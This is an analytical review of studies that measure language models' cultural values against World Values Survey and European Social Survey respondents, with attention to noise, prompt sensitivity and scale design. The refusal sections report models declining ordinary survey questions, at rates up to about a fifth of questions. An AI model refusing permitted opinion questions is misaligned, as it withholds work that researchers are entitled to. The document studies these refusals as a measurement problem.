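Two hypothetical models agree on eight of the ten questions. On the other two, one model answers that most people can be trusted and rates homosexuality 3 out of 10, while the other answers that one must be very careful and rates it 10. Measured in standard deviations of the respondents' answers, the trust answers are 2.24 apart in one direction. The homosexuality ratings, which have a standard deviation of 3.21, are 7 ÷ 3.21 = 2.18 apart in the other. If the two questions have equal weights, these differences almost cancel, and the models are 0.03 map units apart. They would look like copies on the map, although most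 people would say that they hold quite different values.

Standardizing by countries could separate the models again. The gap on trust grows to 5.8 standard deviations. If, for example, a third of the variation in attitudes to homosexuality lay between countries, the gap on that question would grow to only 3.8. The difference of 2.0 would put the models about 0.9 map units apart. So the scaling rule affects which models are neighbours as well as how far apart they are.

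In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, GPT-4o and Yi-6B are half a unit apart on the map, but GPT-4o rated homosexuality 10 in every wording of the prompt, while Yi-6B's rating changed with the wording. Models can also agree on a question and be far apart on the map. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 whenever they answered, so a ten-point scale shows no difference between them on that question. (Nguyen and Ahmad's text adds Phi3-Mini to this group, but their table shows that Phi3-Mini's ratings varied.) On the map, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B have the same horizontal coordinate but are 1.7 units apart vertically, and GPT-4o-mini is more than 2 units from both.

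## Compared with whom do models look alike or extreme?

GPT-4o rates the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, which is above the average of every country in the World Values Survey but is also the most common answer in the United States. Both are true because the model gives a single answer, as an individual does, and individual answers vary far more than national averages.

### One respondent among national averages

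Survey respondents rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable") (Our World in Data, *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified*, 2025). In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) compared Claude with 90 countries, whose averages on this question range from 1.12 to 9.02, so an answer of 10 is higher than any country's average.

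Individual answers cover the whole scale. In the American sample of the World Values Survey (2024), 904 of the 2,552 people who answered chose 10. The table adds Andorra and Greece, each from a separate World Values Survey (2023) file. The figures come from raw counts of the samples, so they only approximate the populations.

| Sample | Average | Standard deviation | Answered 10 | Answered 1 or 10 |
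|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra, 2018 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 53% | 59% |
| United States, 2017 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 35% | 53% |
| Greece, 2017 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 11% | 35% |

A country's average can be 1 or 10 only if every respondent gives that same answer, so both ends of the scale fall outside the range of national averages. By the standard that makes GPT-4o look extreme, the 53% of the American sample who chose 1 or 10 are more extreme than any country.

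### How much do people within a country differ?

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far countries differ in what their people consider important. They used three data sets covering almost 170,000 people: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement. People everywhere rated autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important, and only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that the members of one culture share. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

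How much of the variation lies between countries depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated the share for 243 World Values Survey questions, using about 88,000 respondents in 59 countries. Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, is

variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

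Differences between countries accounted for an average of 31% of the variation in answers to questions about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for migration and 9% for science and technology. This share never exceeded 50% on any question, so answers varied at least as much within countries as between them.

If 31% of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation of country averages is √0.31, or 0.56, times that of individuals. For the homosexuality question, Daryani and colleagues' standard deviation for individuals is 3.21 points, so the one for country averages would be about 1.8 points. An answer of 10 is 3.5 points above the American average, which is 1.0 standard deviation among individual Americans but 1.9 among country averages.

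National averages can still be meaningful. *On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) argues that culture is by definition collective, so a focus on individual differences misses it. It compares a nation to a gravitational field that draws its members towards a central tendency, and says the "miracle of aggregation" removes random variation. It is right about random variation, because for homosexuality, as for trust, sampling error is tiny compared with the differences between countries. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) treats comparing societies and comparing individual minds as separate traditions with different goals, and argues that progress suffers because researchers don't appreciate the difference.

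It isn't obvious which tradition should cover language models. A model learns from text that many people wrote, and many people use the model, so if it gives them all the same answer, it may have some of the influence of a unanimous nation. An opinion held by a third of Americans is ordinary, but it is unusual for a single source to give that opinion to everyone who asks.

One way round the problem is to read a model's probabilities for the answer options as if they were percentages of a population. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev et al., 2025) did this with GPT-3.5 and compared the result with the spread of answers in 64 countries. It used this old model partly because newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities, which were difficult to turn into comparable percentages. When a model puts almost all its probability on one option, the method still produces, in effect,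 a single respondent's answer.

### Is Claude beyond every human population?

Researchers often call a model human-like without specifying which people they mean. Atari, Xue and colleagues object to this in *Which Humans?* (2023). According to Pourdavood's summary, they gave several GPT models the World Values Survey and psychological questionnaires, and the models' answers clustered with those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Psychologists call such populations WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

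In a March 2026 study, Pourdavood concludes that Claude goes beyond the WEIRD countries to positions "that no human population holds". Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 55 World Values Survey questions five times each at temperature 1. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 countries. Its answers correlated most strongly with Germany's averages, at 0.86, and most weakly with Libya's, at 0.28. The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77.

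The choice of questions affects these results. Pourdavood ranked 353 questions by how much the country averages varied and gave priority to the most divisive, because a question on which all countries agree can't show where a model stands among them. This is a sensible way to place Claude, but it probably widens the gap between Germany and Libya, and "a majority of items" means a majority of questions picked for disagreement. The selection may also have made extreme results harder to get, because country averages that differ widely cover more of the scale and leave less room for a model to fall outside them.

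Comparing single answers with averages is a bigger problem. Pourdavood lists ten representative questions on which Claude was out of range, and on nine of them its answer was at one end of the scale. For some of these, we can use the published averages to calculate the minimum share of people who gave the same answer as Claude. If a share p of a country's respondents answers 11 on a scale that ends at 11, everyone else answers 10 or less, so the average is at most 10 + p. In a country that averages 10.74, at least 74% of respondents must therefore have answered 11.

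| Question and scale | Claude's answer | Range of country averages | Minimum share giving Claude's answer in the closest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents beating children (1–10) | 1 | 1.23–6.01 | 77% |
| Women's equal rights (1–11) | 11 | 6.08–10.74 | 74% |
| Men make better leaders (1–4) | 4 | 1.73–3.69 | 69% |
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1–2) | 2 | 1.01–1.64 | 64% |
| Death penalty (1–10) | 1 | 1.67–7.18 | 33% |
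| Homosexual couples as parents (1–5) | 1 | 1.75–4.63 | 25% |

So on four of these six questions, most people in at least one country answer exactly as Claude does. The question about drug addicts has only two options, 1 for respondents who object to them as neighbours and 2 for those who don't. Country averages range from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer puts a person "beyond" all 90 countries.

Pourdavood's confidence intervals measure how consistently Claude answers, not how rare its views are. They come from resampling Claude's five answers to each question, so they have zero width on the 40 of 47 questions where all five answers were identical. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may inflate the apparent extremity, and that Claude may favour endpoints because the prompt told it to select the option that best represents its view.

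The result for the tenth question, on income equality, is harder to explain away. Claude answered 2 out of 10, which isn't an endpoint but is still below every country's average (4.37 to 9.37). Even so, a country that averages 4.37 can contain many people who answer 2.

Claude hardly looks extreme when Pourdavood combines questions into the two axes of the cultural map. Claude scored 1.88 for self-expression and Denmark scored 1.87, so it is accurate to describe Claude either as more self-expressive than all 90 countries or as level with Denmark. On the other axis, Claude was in the range of Protestant Europe.

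### What survives a comparison with individuals?

Claude leans towards Northern Europe whether each country is treated as a single point or as a full distribution of answers. Pourdavood compared Claude with the countries both ways, and they came out in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94).

Claude's positions were also steady. Pourdavood rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay, and opened some of them with "I'm writing to you from" followed by one of twelve countries. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the position that each piece of advice implied. Naming the country didn't change the rating in three-quarters of the comparisons, and when it did, 60% of the changes were towards the country's real average. But none of the advice scored above 9 on a ten-point question, which would put advice about homosexuality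 just inside the range of national averages. Pourdavood points out that the rating model may have avoided the ends of the scale.

At least on single questions, Claude's views fall within the range of human views. Its combination of answers could still be rare. If half of a population gave each of five answers, and the answers were unrelated, only about 3% would give all five. In practice, people who are tolerant on one question tend to be tolerant on others, so the share would be higher. To measure it, a researcher would have to count the people who gave all five answers instead of comparing averages.

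*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does compare models with individual people. It covers seven models, including GPT-5.1, and 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, using 55 questions, five drawn at random from each of eleven subjects. When the prompt contained no information about a user, the average correlation between a model's answers and a person's ranged from 0.34 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models' answers correlated with each other at between 0.59 and 0.93. Zhong and colleagues describe them as "near-identical", which overstates the similarity at the lower end, since a correlation of 0.59 means that two models share only about a third of their variation.

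The models do seem to be closer to one another than to people, but the comparison exaggerates this. Each model's answer was the most frequent of 20 attempts, which removes much of the noise, whereas each person answered once. Individuals also have quirks that averages lack, and this lowers their correlation with anything else. Suppose that a person's answers consist of a profile common to the whole country plus personal deviations, and that the two vary equally across questions. Any two people from that country would then correlate at 0.5. A model with a correlation of 0.86 with the national average would correlate with a typical citizen at

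0.86 × √0.5 = 0.61

Under these assumptions, the model would resemble each citizen more than the citizens resemble each other. A correlation of 0.6 with individuals may therefore be high, even though it looks low next to 0.86.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the models each person's age, education, occupation and similar details. This improved the match for five of the seven models, mainly by moving their answers towards the middle of the person's demographic group. GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's median than the person's own answers were in 81% of cases. For another human from the same group, the figure was about 50%. A good guess from so little information has to stay near the middle. A model can therefore match groups well but miss what distinguishes the people in them, making human populations look too uniform, which is one sense of homogenization.

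### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

In August 2026, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They used the European Social Survey, partly because models have probably met the World Values Survey's questions and published results in training. They asked each model every question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. For each respondent and question, the alignment score was

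1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

If a model answers 7 and a person answers 4 on a question with eleven options, the score is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. Averaging these scores over all the questions gives each person one score per model.

The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares people's views, because the two highest scorers, Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to answer in the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. An earlier Claude model looked more extreme than any nation in Pourdavood's study, while Opus 4.7 looks moderate here. But the two studies used different models, questions, instructions and scoring, so the contrast can't show that Claude changed.

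The largest gap was between countries. Averaged across the models, Sweden scored highest and Bulgaria lowest, a difference of 0.09. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, people who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who felt least comfortable, and women scored 0.01 higher than men. People with more education also scored higher. Most of the models showed similar differences between groups, even though their overall scores differed.

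Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income, religion and age, together explained no more than country did. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the team reweighted each national sample to have the same mix of characteristics, so they did not come from the make-up of the populations. Combining country with the personal characteristics gave the best predictions, which explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variation, so more than half of what makes one European closer to a model than another remains unexplained.

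Individuals overlap even between Sweden and Bulgaria, the two countries furthest apart. By a rough calculation, a randomly chosen Bulgarian would be closer to the models than a randomly chosen Swede about one time in ten, and such reversals would be much more common for most other pairs of countries. The calculation assumes that distributions are bell-shaped and that country explains a fifth of the variation. For a typical model, the country averages have a standard deviation of about 0.025, so individuals within a country would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The gap between the Swedish and Bulgarian averages is 0.09.

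The results changed when the team used only 21 questions from a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, in which respondents rate how similar they are to a fictional person. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less, both in absolute terms and compared with personal characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than personal characteristics did. Wightman and colleagues say that their results support both sides of the debate about nations and individuals, which seems right. Part of the dispute may come from the choice of questions. Fischer and Schwartz mostly studied abstract priorities, on which countries largely agree, while answers to survey questions about same-sex couples or trust in the European Parliament also reflect national politics.

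### Which countries, and which nation?

When researchers compare a model with countries, the result can depend on which countries they choose. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched richer countries better, and that a country's income predicted the match better than whether it was Western. The model also matched East Asia and Russia fairly well. Researchers often use East Asian samples to represent the non-WEIRD world because they are easy to reach. A study that compared a model only with Americans and Japanese might therefore miss much of the cultural bias it would find if it included poorer countries.

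The human baseline also depends on which countries are included. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study to their data, the number of countries rose from 59 to 88 and Western countries counted for more. The new results correlated with the old ones at 0.60, so some subjects that divide one set of countries divide the other much less.

Whether a model looks typical or extreme can depend on which nation it is compared with. A model that rates homosexuality 10 agrees with the majority of the Andorran sample but with one in nine of the Greek sample. In the World Values Survey (2013) data pooled from 1981 to 2008, only 8% of respondents chose 10, and 58% chose 1.

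The choice of nation also changes how different two models look from each other. Suppose one rates homosexuality 7 and another rates it 10. In the World Values Survey (2021) data for Germany in 2013, individual answers had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the models are 0.9 standard deviations apart. In the country with the lowest average, 1.12, at least 88% of respondents must have answered 1. On a scale from 1 to 10, that average limits the standard deviation to

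√((10 − 1.12) × (1.12 − 1)) = 1.03 points

so there the same two models are at least 2.9 standard deviations apart. Yet people who live in that country might well call the models alike, because one is 5.9 points above the national average and the other 8.9.

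## How much of the gap between two models is noise?

If one model rates homosexuality 7 out of 10 and another rates it 10, the gap shows a real difference only if each model would give a similar rating when asked again. Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this rating with thirty different introductions, and its first answer matched only four of the other 29. The ratings were fairly close together, but their standard deviation of 1.23 points is still a large share of a three-point gap.

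### Why does one model give different answers?

One reason two models' answers differ is chance, since a model picks its words partly at random unless the temperature is zero. When Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each question 20 times in identical words, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on 15%.

A temperature of zero removes most of this variation, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it can turn noise into apparent differences. Suppose that, when asked whether most people can be trusted, one model answers yes with a probability of 45% and another with 55%. At temperature zero, the first always answers no and the second always answers yes, so a gap of ten percentage points becomes a gap of a hundred.

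Changes to the prompt matter too, some much more than others. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on opinion questions, including some from the World Values Survey. For each kind of change, they measured the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer to the question.

| What changed | Average share giving the most common answer |
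|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 93% |
| Spelling mistakes | 92% |
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Labels of the options | 77% |
| Layout of the prompt | 74% |
| Order of the options | 33% |

The high figures for rewording fit an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), which found models relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations. The figure for option order is suspiciously low, given that it can't fall below 25% with four options. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched relabelled answers to their original meanings, but not how they matched reordered opinions. If they compared the letters instead of the contents, a model that always chose the same opinion would appear inconsistent.

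Other tests found smaller effects. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had models predict the survey answers of people described in the prompt. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions on the World Values Survey and 22.6% of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's. On an American survey, it changed 9.8% of Sonnet's predictions, while running the same prompt again changed about 1%.

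Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, reversed the answer options for the ten questions behind the cultural map. Answering as a German man, GPT-4o rated the importance of God 6 when 10 meant "very important". When 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which is equivalent to 3 on the original scale. Answering as a Bangladeshi man, it matched the Bangladeshi survey answers on eight of the ten questions in the usual order and on four in reverse. The team ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so chance may explain some of these changes.

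### Format changes against differences between countries

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared how much models' answers change with the format of a question and how much people's answers differ between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Without changing the questions, they reversed the order of the options and, in a separate test, had the models reply with either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

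That is a large effect. All the questions had four options, so one step is a third of the scale, and an average shift of 0.114 equals a one-step change on 62 of the 180 questions. But the yardstick is small because it is a spread of national averages. The smallest change a model can make on a single question is nearly three times as large.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences that a model reveals without being asked about its values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs that differed in one cultural value, such as an individualist and a collectivist version. The five models then rated the letters. Having a model explain its reasons before rating changed its preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but changed its preference on respect for hierarchy by only 0.015. Whether the model was cast as a hiring manager, a job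 applicant or a career coach significantly affected the results for three of the six values. Khan and colleagues consider this change of role trivial, although a coach and a manager might reasonably want different things from a letter.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad measured a model's noise against the differences between models. For each model and question, their noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) is

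NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of ten answers to the same prompt, each with a different random seed (the number that starts the random choices). The second, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation across thirty introductions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The denominator, σ_culture, is the between-model spread, the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. For GPT-4o-mini on signing petitions, the ratio is (0.52 + 0.45) ÷ 0.54, or 1.8. Nguyen and Ahmad treat any ratio above 1 as a failure, because the noise is then larger than the differences it might hide.

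Twelve models and ten questions make 120 model-question pairs. Three had no ratio because a model refused to answer. The remaining 117 pairs had a median ratio of 0.87, with 49 (42%) above 1 and 14 above 2.

| Model | Median NSR | Highest NSR | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 1.78 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 1.41 | 2 of 10 |
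| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1.57 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 3.16 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 5.56 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 2.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 1.90 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 2.34 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.34 | 2.80 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 2.55 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 2.58 | 9 of 10 |

Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38, and the autonomy index was the most reliable, with a median of 0. GPT-4o was much noisier than GPT-4o-mini, so larger models were not always steadier. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that GPT-4o varied its phrasing more and that their software counted the variations as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

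Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Mistral's shift is probably more than one standard deviation of the countries' positions on either axis of the map, enough to move a model from one group of countries to another. But some of that shift may come from missing answers. Mistral gave a usable answer on God and on abortion with only 18 of the 30 introductions, so its average positions in the three tones may be based on different sets of introductions.

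### Refusals as missing data

The refusals that kept AceGPT-7B and Llama 3.1-8B off the map were partly due to chance. AceGPT never answered the question on national pride at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it answered five times out of ten. Llama likewise answered the question on homosexuality three times out of ten.

Researchers have no good way to fill in missing answers. If they recorded a refusal as an answer that never varies, a model that refused every question would look perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad tried assigning AceGPT, an Arabic-focused model, the midpoint of the national pride scale, which placed it nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They present this result only as an illustration because it depends on an answer the model never gave.

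Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also distort the result. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad changed a survey question to ask about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the original. The median ratio on that question was 1.45, and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's wording.

Leaving out questions that a model refuses changes the comparison, because models tend to refuse the most divisive ones. In Wightman and colleagues' study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The team dropped eight questions that at least one model had never answered, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions, so that all ten models could be compared on the same set. The range of the models' alignment scores then widened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16, although removing divisive questions might be expected to make models look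 more alike.

### Is a ratio above 1 fatal?

The formula overstates the noise because it counts some of the same variation twice, so noise may account for less of the gap than it suggests. Phi3-Mini's two noise terms on the trust question are 0.48 and 0.45, which add up to 0.93. But a two-option question scored 1 or 2 can't produce a standard deviation much above 0.5, even if the model picks each option half the time.

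Nguyen and Ahmad added the two kinds of noise together to get a conservative upper limit. If the two are independent, the usual rule is to add their squares and take the square root, which puts about 37 of the 117 pairs above 1 instead of 49. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, though, the published ratios are probably too low. Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a random seed, so the study ran the model at deterministic settings and recorded its sampling noise as zero on every question.

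The denominator is a bigger problem, because it depends on which models are in the panel. Suppose a model's answers vary by 1.5 points. In a panel whose averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, its ratio is 0.5. In a panel of models that mostly agree, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same model's ratio is 1.5. If all models held the same views, the true spread would be zero and almost any noise would make the ratio exceed 1. A high ratio can therefore mean either that models answer inconsistently or that their views are similar.

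Nguyen and Ahmad advise leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's position. This makes sense for deciding which culture a model resembles, but in a study of homogenization it would tend to remove the questions on which models agree, making the models look more diverse.

The spread is an estimate. With twelve models, its standard error is about a fifth of its value, so a ratio slightly above 1 is hard to tell from one slightly below 1.

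### How much does averaging help?

The NSR describes the noise in a single answer, but Nguyen and Ahmad averaged ten introductions for each position on their map. Averaging n independent answers divides the error by √n. At an NSR of 1, the average of thirty independent answers has an error of 1 ÷ √30 ≈ 0.18 of the between-model spread.

A gap between two models contains the errors of both, so its error is √2 times as large if the two are equally noisy. The smallest gap that stands out from noise at the usual 95% level is therefore roughly

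resolution = 1.96 × √2 × NSR ÷ √n

measured in between-model spreads. At an NSR of 1, it is 2.8 spreads with one answer per model, 1.1 with six and 0.5 with thirty. Two models picked at random are typically about 1.1 spreads apart, if the models' averages follow a bell curve. So a single answer from each will usually fail to separate them, while thirty will usually succeed.

This assumes that the answers are independent, but "an average person" and "a typical individual" are nearly the same prompt, and a combative tone may push all ten of its versions in the same direction. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average is

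σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

where σ is the error in one answer. With ρ = 0.3, thirty answers leave an error of 0.57σ instead of 0.18σ, and no number of similar prompts can bring it below 0.55σ. Miller reports a case of this in a reading test with several questions on each passage. Taking the grouping into account made the error bars three times as wide.

Repeating one prompt many times can therefore give false confidence. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), models scored how appropriately language learners had expressed themselves. Repeated scores from one model and prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. When differences between prompts and models also counted as error, reliability fell to 0.74. Spreading the scoring over several prompts and models improved reliability most, and adding repeats improved it least. A researcher comparing models can't average over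 them, but can average over several prompts.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias present every time. All thirty of Nguyen and Ahmad's introductions preceded the same English question, with the options in the same order. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting questions into a yes/no format significantly changed answers across models, tasks and languages. A thousand repeats in that format would reproduce the same distortion with a very small error bar.

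If a bias moves every model equally, the gaps between models stay the same, but their positions relative to countries are wrong. If it affects one model more than another, it can create a gap or hide one. Shuffling the options for every repeat turns an order bias into noise, which averaging can reduce.

Asking every model the same versions of each question also helps, because the researcher can average the gap between two models across versions. Anything that affects both models equally cancels out. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, the combative tone moved the models by an average of 0.51 units towards secular values, and that shared shift would drop out of the gap. Miller recommends such paired comparisons, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that they can reveal differences several times smaller.

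### Subtracting the noise

Noise also makes a whole panel look more diverse than it is, because random errors push models' averages apart. If the errors are independent from model to model,

observed variance = true variance + noise variance ÷ n

so researchers can subtract the last term. Abortion, the least reliable of the ten questions, makes a good test. The models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.46 points, or a variance of 2.13. Across introductions, the variance of a model's answers averages about 2.4, more than half of it due to AceGPT. If the thirty introductions count as independent, the true variance is about 2.13 − 2.4 ÷ 30 = 2.05, which gives a spread of 1.43 points. If they are worth only three independent ones, perhaps one for each tone, the spread falls to about 1.2.

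So even on this question, most of the difference between the models' averages seems to be real. A study that used only one introduction would have found a spread of about √(2.05 + 2.4) = 2.1 points, and overstated the models' diversity by almost half.

Another method is to split the data in half, which avoids the need for a separate estimate of the noise. In their study of everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues split each society's human respondents into two halves and calculated how far the two sets of averages varied together across societies. This shared variation mostly reflects real differences, because chance differences seldom appear in both halves. They found that about a fifth of the variance between societies was sampling noise. Researchers could split a model's repeated answers in the same way, ideally with different wordings of the question in each half.

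### Do current models vary as much?

Most of the models in Nguyen and Ahmad's panel are small, and newer versions have replaced the five that Khan and colleagues tested. In studies of recent models, repeated answers from one model differ less than answers from different models, though sometimes only slightly.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot set-ups, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, twice a day for 30 days. The chatbots rated the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions on the United States from −5 to +5. Two ratings of an action by the same chatbot on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points, while ratings by different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Two settings of Opus 5 differed by 0.38, about as much as same-day ratings by either setting alone.

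Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. Companies also changed their services during the month, with little or no notice to users. The answers from Mistral's chatbot shifted by about a point over 25 days, mostly because of one such change. If one model's answers are from September and another's are from October, an update can therefore look like a difference in opinion.

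*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses questions that are closer to values. It gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe and interesting. Each model's scores varied less across ten repeats than average scores varied between models. Paraphrasing all 18 items changed a model's scores by an average of only 0.15 points on a six-point scale.

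On a second questionnaire, with 42 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as human nature and morality, two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time, and runs of two different models did so 22% of the time. So if each model answers only once, the models' own inconsistency can account for more than half of the disagreement between them. The rate at which a model disagreed with itself ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A single differing answer is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference when both models are as consistent as Opus 5 than when both are as inconsistent as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

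*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar range when 31 models each played the same 30 survey respondents 20 times. Reliability ran from 0.52 to 0.93, where 1 means a simulated person's score never changed between repeats. Most of the leading models were near 0.90, above the published figure of 0.78 for real people who retake a survey. Here reliability rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, from 0.56 for nano to 0.67 for mini and 0.93 for the full model.

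## Do the answer options and the similarity score decide the verdict?

Repeating a question reduces noise, but it can't reveal a difference that the answer options are too coarse to record. Suppose two models' leanings are always a tenth of the scale apart, and the options divide the scale evenly. With two options, the models give different answers to about one question in nine. With four options they differ on one in three, and with ten options on nearly every question.

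A coarse scale barely distorts the average gap between models when there are hundreds of questions. Models rarely differ on a two-option question, but when they do, the difference counts as the full scale, so the average gap still comes out at about a tenth of the scale. The cultural map's ten questions are too few for this to work well. Averaging also can't correct for a ceiling. Three of Nguyen and Ahmad's models rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 whenever they answered, and repeating the question could not show whether any of them would have gone higher on a longer scale.

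In their hiring test, Khan and colleagues had models judge cover letters on four-, five- and six-point scales. The number of points significantly changed the models' preferences on five of the six cultural values, but the effects were below 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. On some values, whether a model compared two letters directly or rated each separately had a larger effect, up to 0.17. Preferences were generally more spread out in direct comparisons and closer to neutral in separate ratings.

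### How forced choice makes a leaning look firm

A forced choice makes the respondent pick one option and offers no neutral answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), used it to test whether models have consistent preferences. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model made each choice 20 times, ten times in each order. The team then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ that fitted the choices as closely as possible:

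P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ uses the bell curve to convert a number of standard deviations into a probability. Forced choice doesn't produce a consistent ranking by itself. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of held-out choices for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that picked at random. On average, GPT-4o picked its preferred outcome in a pair 90.3% of the time. The random chooser scored 58.7%, because 20 coin tosses seldom split exactly ten to ten.

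It can still make a slight preference look strong, because the choices depend only on the gap in utility relative to the noise. Suppose two models each have a utility gap of 0.1 between two outcomes. A model with noise of σ = 0.5 picks the better outcome 56% of the time, while one with σ = 0.05 picks it 92% of the time, even though both prefer it by the same amount.

The team's best-known result shows how much can depend on this. They modelled the utility of saving N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, this exchange rate is

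e^(difference in b ÷ a)

A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives has a small a, which inflates the exchange rate. With a = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in b produces a rate of ten to one. If σ is 1, the model would then save the Japanese person instead of the American only 56% of the time. These values are invented, and GPT-4o's preference may be much stronger, but a high exchange rate alone doesn't show that a preference is strong.

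### What happens when models can decline to choose?

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of lives across the same 11 countries, but had GPT-4o answer on rating scales. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time, so all the countries scored 0.50. On a four-point scale without a middle option, its answers ranked the countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the way researchers ask largely constructs such answers. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they tested the general finding of unequal values but not the figure of ten to one.

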